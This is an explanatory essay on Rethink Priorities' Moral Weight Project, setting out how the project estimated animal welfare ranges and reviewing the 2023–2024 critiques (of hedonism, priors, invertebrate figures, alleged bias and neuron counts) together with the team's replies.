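# Critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project and the team's replies

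## What the project estimated and how, 2021 to January 2023

The Moral Weight Project is an attempt to compare how much good and bad experience animals of different species can have. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism (the movement that uses evidence to find where money and effort do the most good), launched it in May 2021 and finished the main research by October 2022. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, led the work. In January 2023 the organisation published figures for eleven farmed species: pigs, chickens, salmon, carp, octopuses, crabs, crayfish, shrimp, bees, silkworms and black soldier flies. It estimated that chickens have about a third of the human range of experience and bees about 7%. According to the *Moral Weight Explainer*, Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors, began to use the figures in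 its evaluations in 2023.

### Why donors wanted a common unit

A donor with a fixed budget who wants to do the most good has to choose between helping people and helping animals. Benefits to people could already be measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, the unit used by GiveWell, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, which advise donors or make grants. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy human life. No such unit covered the benefit to a hen of moving out of a cage. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* gives the example of choosing between spending $1,000 to prevent blindness in humans and spending $1,000 on campaigns for factory-farmed chickens. The same difficulty arises when comparing animals of different species. The team's journal paper, *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), gives the examples of deciding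 whether docking a piglet's tail is worse than trimming a hen's beak, or whether trimming a beak is worse than clipping a salmon's fin. Without data, people settle such questions by guesswork or by sympathy for the more familiar animal.

Some effective altruists had used a "moral weight discount" to convert chicken welfare directly into DALYs, asking at what point one should be indifferent between improving chickens' lives and saving a year of healthy human life. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* warns that this question easily turns into one about how much people do value chickens, which a survey could answer. The team wanted to know how much people ought to value the improvement, so it adopted moral assumptions under which the answer depends on what animals can feel.

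The project's central concept is the welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have at one time. The team compared welfare to water and animals to buckets, some of which may be larger than others. Multiplying the welfare range by lifespan gives the capacity for welfare, the total an individual could have over its life. For humans, the team defined "best" as the average welfare of the average person in full health, which is well below the greatest bliss a person could feel. It chose this level because a DALY is a year at that level and it wanted its figures to convert into DALYs.

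### The assumptions

Under hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasures and pains, an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its best and worst feelings can be, and a human ability such as abstract thought matters only if it makes feelings more intense. The team expected other theories of welfare to change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, an estimate that critics disputed from 2023 on.

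Unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them, rules out any further discount based on species. Given both assumptions, an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare, and over a fixed period such as a year, only its welfare range matters. The team also assumed utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximise expected welfare. Faunalytics points out that this assumption is needed to rank interventions but not to estimate welfare ranges.

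The team also made two assumptions about symmetry. The first, valence symmetry, is that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts in opposite directions. The second is that each species' welfare range extends equally far above and below a neutral point, at which life is neither good nor bad for the individual. Fischer was not attached to the second assumption, and told a reader that the team made it "purely to simplify the project". It does not affect the size of a welfare range, but it does affect the conversion into DALYs.

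### From theories of feeling to scored traits

An earlier report by Jason Schukraft for Rethink Priorities had concluded that no good objective measure yet existed for the intensity of experiences such as a chicken's pain. The team therefore started from theories of what valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad) is for. On one theory, feelings represent what is good or bad for an organism's survival and reproduction, and to what degree. On another, they give an animal a common scale for weighing, say, food against danger. On a third, they help animals learn by attaching a reward or penalty to what they have just done. If any of these theories is right, animals with richer representations, more complex decisions or a wider emotional life might also have more intense feelings, a conjecture on which the whole method depends.

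From these theories the team drew up a list of over 90 proxies, which are observable traits that might bear on intensity. They include parental care, anxiety-like behaviour, play and reversal learning (the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another). The team consisted of three philosophers, two comparative psychologists, two fish welfare researchers, two entomologists, an animal welfare scientist and a veterinarian. They searched the published literature up to August 2022 for each pairing of trait and species. If nobody had studied the species, they looked at its family and then its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each pairing but often spent two or three.

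Each pairing received one of five verdicts: likely no (a probability of up to 25% that the species has the trait), lean no (25% to 50%), unknown, lean yes (50% to 75%) or likely yes (above 75%). The verdicts concern whether a species has a trait at all, so a hen's care for her chicks and a human parent's care for a child both count as parental care. Rethink Priorities ran two checks on the results. In one, the team found a double standard in the verdicts on transitive inference (working out that A beats C from A beating B and B beating C). Honey bees had a "lean yes" and pigs a "lean no", so the team changed the verdict for pigs to "lean yes". In the other, outside readers re-examined 15% of the traits for each kind of animal. They changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes" but did not change any yes to a no or any no to a yes.

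Unknowns were very common, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits, while findings that an animal lacked a trait were rare. In the literature review, "unknown" nominally meant a 50% chance that the animal had the trait, but the calculation treated it as zero, according to *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Laura Duffy's technical account for the team. Duffy expected this choice to bias the estimates downwards for several animals. Because "lean no" and "likely no" kept their small probabilities, a trait that researchers had looked for and probably not found could, oddly, add more to a species' score than one nobody had ever studied.

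### The models and the adjustments

The team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly drawn inputs to show how uncertain the result is. For each trait, the program drew a probability from the range assigned to the verdict on that trait, then used it to decide whether the animal had the trait in that run. A pig with a "likely yes" for learned taste aversion would get a probability between 0.75 and 1, and so would usually score the point. Traits that the team felt confident about counted five times as much as the rest. The program added up the points, applied a formula that differed from model to model, and divided the result by the score of a human credited with every trait. It did this 10,000 times for each species and model.

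Accounts differ on whether the project used eight models or nine. Duffy explains that the team simulated eight and then added a ninth, which needed no simulation because it sets an animal's welfare range equal to its neuron count as a fraction of the human count. The team weighted all nine equally.

Five of the eight simulated models count traits, using the full list, the list without social traits, or only the high-confidence traits. Two of these five also cube the total, which widens the differences between species. An animal with half the human score has a range of 0.5 in a plain model and 0.125 in a cubed one. A sixth model focuses on traits related to pleasure and pain. The last two are based on opposing views of intelligence. The "higher/lower pleasures" model follows John Stuart Mill's idea that greater mental powers make greater welfare possible. The "undiluted experience" model is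 based on the idea that a simpler mind feels things more strongly because it cannot reason its feelings away, as when a pet panics because its owner is packing for a short trip.

The team had built other models and left four of them out in January 2023, for reasons that Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, sets out briefly:

- The Equality Model gives every sentient animal the human range. Critics could have accused the team of stacking the deck in favour of animals, though the project's later book gave the model a small weight.
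- The Quantitative Model needed measured quantities where the others needed only a yes or a no, and too many were missing. Fischer had commissioned the research for it specially, and told a reader that the team had to fill in many values "semi-arbitrarily".
- The Grouped Proxy Model and the JND Model (the initials usually stand for "just noticeable difference") relied on assumptions beyond the project's main ones.

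The team then made two adjustments, the first for the rate of experience. Some animals may have more moments of experience per second than humans do, and a possible sign of this is their critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Schukraft had estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks that rate. The product is 28%, and the team scaled the adjustment down accordingly. The adjustment raises the estimate for animals with faster vision than ours, in some models above the human level.

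The other adjustment is for the probability of sentience, the chance that the animal has valenced experiences. The team began with estimates that three Rethink Priorities researchers had made in 2019. Several species had no 2019 estimate, so the team started with another animal's, using the figures for crabs for salmon, for example. It then updated the estimates on the behavioural evidence, giving little weight to behaviour that humans can also produce unconsciously. The median probabilities were 97% for pigs, 90% for chickens, 42% for bees, 33% for salmon and 22% for black soldier flies. The program then multiplied each welfare range by the probability of sentience.

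### The January 2023 figures

The table gives the results for six of the eleven species, with the human range as 1.

| Animal | Median (50th percentile) | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 | 0.196 |

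The spread is very wide, and much of it comes from disagreement between the models. The neuron-count model produces the very low figures. In Duffy's calculations, which differ slightly from the published table, the 5th percentile for pigs is 0.199 without that model and 0.005 with it, while the median falls only from 0.565 to 0.512. The undiluted experience model produces the values above 1. The choice of the median as the headline number also matters, because a few extreme runs can shift the mean a lot; for shrimp, Duffy's mean is more than six times her median.

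Rethink Priorities called the figures "placeholders" and did not rest its own view on them alone. It stated that view in three claims, each with a credence, or degree of confidence:

- None of the vertebrates studied (pigs, chickens, carp and salmon) has a welfare range more than double that of any other (credence 0.7).
- The ranges of humans and of these vertebrates lie within a factor of ten of one another (0.65).
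- All the invertebrates studied have ranges within a factor of a hundred of those of the vertebrates (0.6).

These claims seem to conflict with the table because they assume hedonism and that the animal is sentient, whereas the table's figures are reduced to account for the chance that the animal feels nothing. In the table, the pig's median is about nine times the salmon's. Dividing each median by the animal's median probability of sentience, which only roughly undoes the adjustment, gives about 0.53 for pigs and 0.17 for salmon, a ratio of about three. The team suspected that fish scored low largely because of a lack of research, so it was willing to bet on a ratio of two or less.

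### From a welfare range to DALYs

Fischer used invented inputs to show how a welfare range would enter a cost-effectiveness estimate for a campaign that moves hens from conventional cages to a cage-free aviary. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a human's, so that if humans run from −50 to 50, chickens run from −5 to 5. Suppose also that a caged hen is on average half as badly off as she could be, at −2.5, and a hen in an aviary a quarter as badly off, at −1.25. The move then gains each hen 1.25 units. Averting a DALY is worth the positive half of the human range for a year, or 50 units. Dividing 1.25 by 50 gives 0.025 DALYs per chicken per year, so moving forty hens for one year would equal one year of healthy human life. With the published median of 0.332 in place of 10%, the move would be worth 0.083 DALYs per chicken per year, and it would take about twelve hens to equal that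 year.

The answer depends on where the neutral point lies. The project's introductory post gave 0.0125 for the same inputs because it followed the DALY framework in treating the whole human range as positive, which doubles the value of a healthy year. Fischer also considered a chicken whose life can go nine times as badly as it can go well, with a range from −9 to 1, and humans with a range from 0 to 100. He gave the gain in that case as 0.225 DALYs, but on those numbers it should be 0.0225 (a quarter of 9, divided by 100). The gain is 0.225 only if the human range is as lopsided as the chicken's.

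### Why one person does not equal three chickens

Fischer said that the median of 0.332 for chickens compares how intense feelings can get at a single moment and leaves out how long the individual lives. He was replying to the conclusion that a median of 0.332 makes three chickens worth one human being. In his example, an animal has half the human range and lives 10 years, while a human lives 80, so the human's capacity for welfare is 16 times the animal's. By the same calculation, it would take roughly 480 farmed chickens, each with a range of 0.332 and a life of six months, to match one human lifetime.

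Even that larger number is seldom the one a donor needs, because donors rarely choose between creating a chicken and creating a person. They usually choose between options such as a year of less suffering for many hens and some added years of human life. For that, they need both the welfare range and an estimate of how well or badly the hens are doing, since the range only sets the limits within which the hens' welfare can vary.

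One reader asked whether this meant he was worth about 50 chickens. Fischer answered that the reader could draw that conclusion if he accepted four assumptions: that his value lies only in the welfare he can generate, that welfare is determined by the intensity of pleasures and pains, that these can be added up symmetrically, and that the indirect effects of helping humans or animals do not count. Another reader warned that people would share the chart without such caveats, and Rethink Priorities added a clarification to its Twitter thread.

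## 2023: objections to hedonism, to setting intuitions aside and to the invertebrate figures

### Goods that most animals lack

In a comment under Fischer's post the day after the estimates appeared, Joel Tan of CEARCH, a group that researches which causes to fund, objected to the assumption of hedonism. Tan thinks life, freedom, achievement and love are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring. If these goods matter enough and most animals cannot have them, a healthy year of human life is worth far more than a year of an animal's life, even allowing for how intensely the animal can suffer.

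In *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, the team had tried to put an upper limit on this difference. Their test case was an objective list theory, on which welfare consists of several things, including pleasure, that are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. In their example, Tortured Tim is in extreme physical pain but has friends, love and knowledge. The team holds that he is still badly off, because it would make no sense for him, for his own sake, to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner. Suppose that pleasure and pain alone can move a person between −50 and 50. If Tim's other goods leave him below zero, they are worth less than 50, so adding them widens the range from 100 to at most 150.

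Torture might also destroy some of those goods, such as autonomy. Rethink Priorities therefore supposes that there are ten of them, equally valuable, and that Tim has lost five. The surviving five are worth less than 50, so all ten are worth less than 100, and the range grows to 200. Ten matching evils, such as being violated, bring it to 300. For an animal that can have none of these goods or evils, the welfare range relative to a human's falls by two thirds. To be cautious, the team allowed for a factor of ten. The result depends heavily on the guess that half the goods survive torture. If only one in ten survives, the same arithmetic gives a range of 1,100, which is eleven times the hedonic range and so exceeds the factor of ten the team allowed for.

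Some readers of Rethink Priorities' argument rejected the verdict on Tim. One, who writes as Larks, described a man who has frostbite on a trek to the North Pole but is with his oldest friends and keeping a promise to his grandfather. Larks thought the man's welfare at that moment could well be positive. Fischer agreed that such goods can outweigh a lot of pain, but they no longer seemed to him to do so once he imagined hypothermia setting in. He also reported that committed objective list theorists accept that Tim's life is worth living under torture, so the thought experiment would not produce agreement by itself.

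Another reader, Leonard, asked about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a woman called Sarah perfect bliss but no real friends or achievements. Many people would advise her to choose a modestly pleasant real life instead, which suggests that non-hedonic goods weigh more than the best pleasures. Fischer showed that tripling the welfare range can account for this. If pleasure tops out at 100 and the other goods at 200, a real life with 25 units of pleasure and half the other goods scores 125. Leonard answered that the result depends on how much of the possible non-hedonic value an ordinary life contains. If Sarah's real life offers 10 units of pleasure and only a tenth of the other goods, it beats the machine only if those goods are worth more than 900 in total, which makes the full range more than ten times that of pleasure alone. But Leonard granted that few people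 would think such goods outweigh the most terrible suffering, and suffering is the main concern when donors consider helping animals.

Fischer replied to Tan that corporate campaigns would still look very good in many calculations even if non-hedonic goods widened the human range a hundredfold relative to every other animal's. This reply did not depend on Tim. The table applies the three cuts to the median for chickens. The third column uses the invented example of hens moving from cages to an aviary. The last column starts from an old Open Philanthropy estimate that Rethink Priorities quoted: if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, corporate campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top health charities.

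| Cut | Chicken welfare range | Hens moved for a year to equal one DALY | Campaigns' advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.332 | 12 | 3,300 times |
| Two thirds | 0.111 | 36 | 1,100 times |
| Factor of 10 | 0.033 | 120 | 330 times |
| Factor of 100 | 0.0033 | 1,200 | 33 times |

On that estimate Fischer is right. For health charities to come out ahead on Tan's grounds alone, non-hedonic goods would have to widen the human range more than 3,000-fold. Nobody who agrees that Tim is badly off can accept that, unless torture destroys almost everything else of value in his life. A critic must therefore deny that Tim is badly off or that pleasures and other goods add up on a single scale. A critic could also dispute the figure of 10,000, which dates from 2016 and which Open Philanthropy no longer relied on by 2023.

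### Whether to ignore one's prior beliefs

Even a reader who accepts hedonism may be unable to believe that a chicken has a welfare range a third as large as a human's. Nuño Sempere's *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) expressed this doubt using Bayes' theorem, which revises a belief according to how probable the new evidence would be if the belief were true. As his prior, or starting belief, Sempere put a 40% chance on not caring about chicken suffering at all, and the other 60% on caring between 1/5,000 and 1/100 as much as he cares about a human's contentment, moment for moment.

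Sempere also assumed a 50% chance that the research had gone wrong. In that case, he took 50,000 evenly spaced values to be equally likely results. Otherwise, he assumed the published figure would be within a factor of ten of the true one. The published figure, 0.332, was far more than ten times nearly every value he thought possible, so in his calculation it was mainly evidence of error. His average value for a chicken rose only from 0.00172 to 0.00196, while his probability that the research had gone wrong rose from 50% to 99.5%. He concluded that people with a firm prior, or with enough doubt about the analysis, can ignore the results, though the team had advised against this.

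He acknowledged taking shortcuts by using the point estimate without the wide interval around it and by treating a welfare range as if it were the value of a chicken relative to a human. He called the exercise an illustration and said that anyone making an important decision should commission a complete version.

The result depends heavily on how confident the prior is. Sempere noted that a less certain person could mix in a uniform distribution. If a tenth of the prior weight goes to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the rest of his set-up stays the same, the final average is about 0.095, nearly fifty times his figure. The new prior averages 0.05 before any evidence, and updating on the published estimate almost doubles that, whereas the same update barely changed the average of his original prior.

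Fischer answered that people should basically ignore their priors about animals' welfare ranges, for three reasons. First, such priors are probably about something else, such as how much Sempere cares about chickens rather than how intensely chickens can feel. Second, they are uncalibrated, because forecasters learn by seeing their forecasts succeed or fail, and nobody will soon find out whether a guess about a chicken's pain was right. Third, they are biased. Elsewhere in the project's posts, Fischer cited an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues (2011) in which participants thought a marsupial from Papua New Guinea less likely to be able to suffer when it was merely suggested that people hunt it for food. He added that anyone who relies on such a prior has no answer to someone who uses the same method to assign very low value to other humans.

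Sempere agreed with the first reason, which he had stated himself, and doubted the second. He thought the third hardly applies to someone who is only describing what he values. That defence limits his criticism, because a calculation about his own values cannot show that the estimates of chickens' feelings are too high.

Fischer had argued more broadly against such reactions in an earlier post in the series, where he asked whether the project would be discredited if its method gave chickens and humans equal moral weight. Some people would reject that result because it seems to require moving massive amounts of money to helping animals. Fischer replied that this follows only if one adds a moral theory such as utilitarianism, which then deserves equal scrutiny. He added that nobody should deny that people are dying of preventable diseases just because admitting it would create demanding duties.

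Other people would not believe that a hen could suffer as intensely as a person. Fischer argued that the theories of feeling behind the project allow for this. One animal might distinguish 99 grades of pain and another only three, with the worst pain equally bad for both. A chicken might even need stronger pain than a person to learn to avoid harm, because it presumably cannot reason about future harm. Fischer claimed only that a hedonist should not start out thinking equal intensity very unlikely, not that the two are in fact equal.

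The argument about unwelcome consequences succeeds, since the cost of helping chickens is no evidence about what they feel, but it doesn't follow that people should ignore their priors about intensity. Rethink Priorities says it has no independent way to check whether its estimates are accurate, so the scored traits aren't calibrated against outcomes either. One reader, LGS, pointed out that choosing the proxies takes intuition. Bias can also affect both sides. Tan suspected motivated reasoning in much of the criticism, including his own, and Fischer acknowledged that he had spent much of the previous twelve years on animal-related issues.

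A better prior than Sempere's is also possible. Michael St. Jules, who had helped with the project, suggested splitting the comparison into two ratios: the best human flourishing to the worst human suffering, and the worst human suffering to the worst chicken suffering. The second ratio is the relevant one. Fischer's worries about calibration and bias are reasons to hold such a prior tentatively rather than to drop it.

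### Bees, salmon and missing evidence

The team did not fully trust its own estimates either. The median was higher for bees (0.071) than for salmon (0.056), which Rethink Priorities found implausible. It kept the result because it worried about a bias towards vertebrates, thought bees "really impressive", saw that the two ranges overlapped a great deal and knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. One reader replied that the ranking made it harder for him to give the estimates much credence.

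St. Jules attributed the ranking mainly to salmon's low probability of sentience, which was taken from the estimate for crabs. Without the adjustment for probability of sentience, salmon and bees both score about 0.17, so the models' estimates of how intensely the two can feel, if they feel at all, are almost the same. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two people who investigated the project's grant at Open Philanthropy, had earlier given rainbow trout, which belong to the salmon family, a 70% chance of being conscious and fruit flies 25%. At 70%, the salmon's figure would be about 0.12, well above the bee's. Fischer agreed that small changes to the method could reorder the species. The anomaly is a good reason to disregard the order of neighbouring species in the table, but it is weak evidence that the proxies themselves favour insects.

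Rethink Priorities also raised a more general objection to its own estimates. The literature review rarely found that an animal lacks a trait, yet many of the traits seem implausible for many of the animals, so the estimates are probably too high. Rethink Priorities called this a good objection and accepted that a discount of perhaps 25% to 50% might make sense, though not one of 90%. A 25% to 50% discount would put chickens between 0.17 and 0.25 and bees between 0.04 and 0.05.

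The team may have conceded too much in accepting that its estimates could be too high. In November 2023 a reader, Moritz Stumpe, asked how they could be too high when every unknown already counted as zero. Fischer answered that unknowns differ from negative findings, and that the team had penalised species for negative findings. This conflicts with Duffy's technical account, in which a negative finding adds more to a score than an unknown does, so the shortage of negative findings does not by itself inflate the scores. The scores are too high only if some "yes" verdicts are wrong, which could happen if researchers seldom publish failures to find a trait.

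Rethink Priorities recommended that readers who doubt these animals are sentient substitute their own probability of sentience. But it saw no good argument for going below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates, and it expected the resulting discounts to be "fairly modest". The discount is modest for chickens, where moving from 90% to 30% divides the median by three, to 0.11. For bees, moving from 42% to 1% divides it by 42, to 0.0017, and black soldier flies drop from 0.013 to about 0.0006. By the team's own minimum, a reasonable sceptic could therefore value a bee's welfare range at about a six-hundredth of a human's, rather than the fourteenth in the table.

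The insect figures are even less reliable for larvae. In March 2023 Fischer told St. Jules that it was "probably fine" to use the silkworm estimate for black soldier fly larvae and mealworms. Duffy later said that Fischer had included silkworms to see what the model implied, and had not really thought it should extend to juveniles.

### From welfare ranges to grants

A critic on the discussion site LessWrong accused Rethink Priorities of switching between two claims. The critic said that the team, when challenged, defends the modest claim that it compares how good and bad animals' experiences can get, but otherwise advances the bold claim that this comparison should decide how to divide resources between species. As evidence, the critic cited the team's statements that its figures help in weighing animal welfare reforms against saving human lives, and that people who reject its assumptions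 should not ignore its results.

An employee in another department of Rethink Priorities replied that the ranges are reasonable provisional moral weights for anyone who accepts the assumptions, and that rejecting the assumptions is also reasonable. The employee calculated that, after adjusting for lifespan and cutting the figure by two thirds to account for non-hedonic goods, one human life would equal about 20,000 bee lives. The critic's figure of 16 chickens to one human came from an invented example about an unnamed animal.

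The charge fails as an accusation of bad faith, because Fischer stated the conditions from the start. He repeated them in 2024 in a comment on *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, where he said that differences in capacity for welfare are, in themselves, "something more modest" than moral weights. The charge has more merit as a description of how people use the figures. Fischer explained that the team published numbers already adjusted for sentience because it knew people would want a single number per species for their models. By March 2023 he was complaining that people multiplied headcounts by 0.332 and left out lifespans and average welfare levels.

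Later that year, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used the figures to urge Open Philanthropy to spend more on animal welfare. It had received an average of 17% of the foundation's "neartermist" funding (money for present problems rather than the long-term future), and the writer wanted that share to approach a majority over several years. The writer argued that, with Rethink Priorities' weights, cage-free campaigns do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. To reject this conclusion, the writer said, the foundation would have to hold that pleasure and pain make up only about 0.1% of human welfare, that human welfare counts 1,000 times as much as the same amount of animal welfare, or some milder combination of the two. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 for research on moral weight and related questions, partly because it thought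 the results might help it "prioritize across causes".

Emily Oehlsen, who led the foundation's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that it put the gap within a factor of ten, well within the margin of error. Instead of Rethink Priorities' weights, the foundation used lower ones of its own, based partly on Muehlhauser's past work. Another reason she gave for the difference was that campaigners had already taken many of the strongest opportunities, so a further grant would be only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis behind the post. She also said the calculation implied a much wider welfare range than the foundation's, an issue she linked to whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good.

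Oehlsen calculated that a factor of 1,000 implies that 0.85 years of improved conditions for one chicken are worth a year of human life. The published median range of 0.332 is too low to produce that result by itself. If the range is symmetrical around the neutral point, even moving a chicken from the worst possible life to the best would be worth only 0.66 DALYs a year, so it would take a year and a half to equal one year of healthy human life. The factor of 1,000 must therefore also depend on the assumption that suffering can be much worse than good health is good. It remained unclear how much of the disagreement came from moral weights, because Oehlsen was wary of publishing precise but very uncertain numbers.

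In the discussion under Oehlsen's reply, Carl Shulman, speaking only for himself, argued that Rethink Priorities had largely built its conclusions into its method by fixing the value of a human and expressing every animal's value as a fraction of it. In his example, there is a 99% chance that an elephant and a fruit fly matter equally and a 1% chance that the elephant matters a million times more because its brain does so much more processing. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, the elephant's expected value is about 10,000. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1, the fly's expected value is about 0.99, so the two look almost equal. Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem. Medians avoid this form of the problem because inverting a ratio also inverts its median. But a donor who wants to maximise expected welfare needs a mean, which depends on the choice of unit.

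Fischer replied that the team had considered the problem at length and still thought its approach worth developing. He said that larger brains might make pain more intense, but might also reduce the need for intense pain. He added that, in a sound method, an improbable theory should not determine the answer just because it implies the biggest gap between species. He accepted that Shulman had raised "significant concerns" and said the team would look into how much those concerns changed its results.

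## 2024: the charge of animal-friendly choices, neuron counts and the book's revised figures

In October 2024 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether $100 million would do more good in animal welfare or in global health. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had recently relied on the Moral Weight Project's figures when it named factory farming one of the world's most pressing problems. In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, Nick Laing wrote that seven of the first fifteen debate week posts cited the project. He argued that the project's team had favoured animals at four points in its method, though he did not argue that any of the four choices was wrong.

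### Laing's four choices

Laing runs a human-welfare organisation and said this puts him on the human-biased side of effective altruism, though he thought he would rank in the top 1% of the general public for friendliness to animals. His first complaint was that he could find nobody on the team who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. He would have liked one or two sceptics. He quoted Fischer's admission that he was "not above motivated reasoning", and also Fischer's defence that he had often criticised pro-animal arguments. Laing put numbers on the other three choices but not on this bias.

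| Choice | Possible effect on the figures | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming hedonism | 1.5 to 10 times | The team's own discussion |
| Giving neuron counts little weight | 1.5 to 5 times | The team's own figures |
| Not discounting animal behaviour | 2 to 10 times | Laing's guess |

Multiplying the low ends gives 4.5 and multiplying the high ends gives 500, so Laing concluded that other choices could have made the figures 5 to 500 times lower. For chickens, that would mean a welfare range between 0.07 and 0.0007 instead of 0.332.

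The upper total is too high by Laing's own reasoning. In an earlier version he let neuron counts alone cut the figures a hundredfold, and he left out the tenfold cut for behaviour because heavy weight on neuron counts would already account for most of it. Vasco Grilo, a regular contributor to the Forum, then pointed out that a hundredfold cut would require almost total reliance on neuron counts. Laing lowered that cut to fivefold but included the tenfold cut for behaviour in his new total. If the two cuts overlap as he first thought, the most he can claim is about 100. On Grilo's estimates, chicken campaigns are about 1,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, so even a 500-fold cut would leave them three times as cost-effective.

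Fischer answered that three other choices had gone against animals:

- The team gave no credit for abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields, and credited humans with every trait on the list.
- It treated missing evidence and negative findings as signs of a smaller range.
- It gave considerable weight to measures of the nervous system that, in its own view, imply implausibly large differences between species. It did so largely out of respect for people who use them.

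Fischer said that crediting humans with every trait meant no animal could have a larger welfare range than ours. That holds for a plain count of traits but not for the published results, since Duffy gives octopuses a 95th percentile of 1.527. Laing doubted that any of the three choices would change the results by more than a factor of two. He is right about pigs, because doubling their 0.515 brings them level with humans, but the figure for a little-studied animal such as a shrimp could rise by a much larger factor before reaching that level.

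Fischer's main reply was that "the ultimate question is whether our decisions were wrong", not whether someone can call them animal-friendly. He said a critic would need one of three things to undermine the results: a reason to think another team would find chicken pain much less intense, a reason to trust neuron counts, or a principled way to discount behaviour. Discounting it without a principle would let people's biases "run wild".

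This reply rebuts the use of Laing's multipliers as evidence of error, because a list of choices that raised the figures cannot show that the figures are too high. But it doesn't establish that the choices were right. The scoring gives a pig that shows anxiety-like behaviour the same point as a human, which is also an assumption about how much a trait reveals. The *Moral Weight Explainer* defends yes-or-no scoring as coarse but necessary, because researchers measure traits inconsistently. That is a practical reason to leave out degrees, but it is no evidence that the degrees are equal.

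The complaint about the researchers' backgrounds is hard to assess in the same way. One reader argued that the bias runs in the other direction, because every researcher is human and someone with no information would start by counting all individuals equally, so even animal advocates lean towards their own species. Another replied that one could equally start by giving the same weight to every cell, atom or neuron, which would favour large animals. Neither starting point is neutral. Because the method involves so many judgement calls, the best test of bias would be for people with other sympathies to make them again. A critic asked for an independent project of that kind in 2025.

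### Whether experiences differ in size

Laing wanted to discount behaviour because he suspected that when a human and a shrimp both act anxiously, the human's experience is more intense or "bigger sized". Michael St. Jules proposed checking intensity by looking for panic-like behaviour, which he considered the best evidence that an animal can suffer disabling pain. The team had found such behaviour in pigs and chickens but had no evidence either way for shrimp. St. Jules thought humans respond to threats in more varied and flexible ways because they are more intelligent, and he would not say that young children suffer less because their responses are less flexible.

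The idea of size came from the economist Philip Trammell, who wrote about it during the same debate week. Suppose that one person has an aching arm and another has two arms that ache just as intensely. The second person is worse off because the pain takes up more of the experience, although no part of it is more intense. Similarly, regaining sight in one eye adds to what a person sees without shrinking what the other eye already saw. On the version Trammell favours, the welfare in an experience is the sum of the intensities of all its equal-sized parts. A fly might then feel as intensely as a person and still have far less welfare at stake, because its experience is smaller.

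Trammell and Fischer disagree most clearly about split-brain patients. Both accept the strong evidence that cutting the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain produces two separate streams of experience, each of which feels one side of the body. According to Trammell, Fischer thinks each stream keeps about 99% of the original capacity for welfare, so an ice bath is 1.98 times as bad for a split-brain patient as for anyone else. Trammell thinks it is about 0.99 times as bad, because each stream is half the size. Fischer's answer follows if only intensity matters, but Trammell's is easier to believe, since the operation adds nothing to the brain and leaves the body as it was.

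If Trammell is right, the project's figures leave out a factor that could be large. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer summarized the project's main finding: the pain many farmed animals can feel is probably not much less intense than human pain. That could be true even if the animals' welfare ranges were much smaller than ours. But Trammell offers no way to measure the size of a chicken's experience, so his argument supports a discount but not a particular figure.

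### The case for and against counting neurons

Several writers widely read among effective altruists, including the philosopher William MacAskill, had used neuron counts as a rough guide to moral weight. Neurons can be counted, and a larger brain might support a larger experience. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this measure a chicken would count for about 1/390 of a human. Adam Shriver set out the team's objections in Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*.

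In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver granted that neuron counts are convenient because they are numerical, scientists can in principle measure them, and they roughly match both animals' mental abilities and people's intuitions about which animals matter more. He added that using them is clearly better than ignoring animals' interests. But none of this shows that having more neurons makes feelings more intense, so he looked for an argument that would.

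Shriver doubted both steps of one possible argument, that more neurons bring more intelligence and that more intelligence brings more moral weight. A brain's processing power also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are, and how quickly they send signals and recover. Some of these factors favour small brains. Most people would not dismiss the pain of children or of people with cognitive impairments because of their intelligence test scores.

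More neurons might also produce more feeling. In one study, people with a thicker cortex in a particular region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies link greater pain to less volume in brain areas associated with pain. Brain scans show more activity in some regions during pain, yet after hundreds of experiments neuroscientists still can't reliably identify pain from a scan in all conditions. Shriver concluded that the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons.

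A third argument is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons for each ability relevant to welfare, so the count might show how many such abilities it has. Bees are a problem for this argument because they have very few neurons yet play, use one sense to recognise objects they have met through another, and adapt to new tasks. Shriver thought it better to test for the abilities directly.

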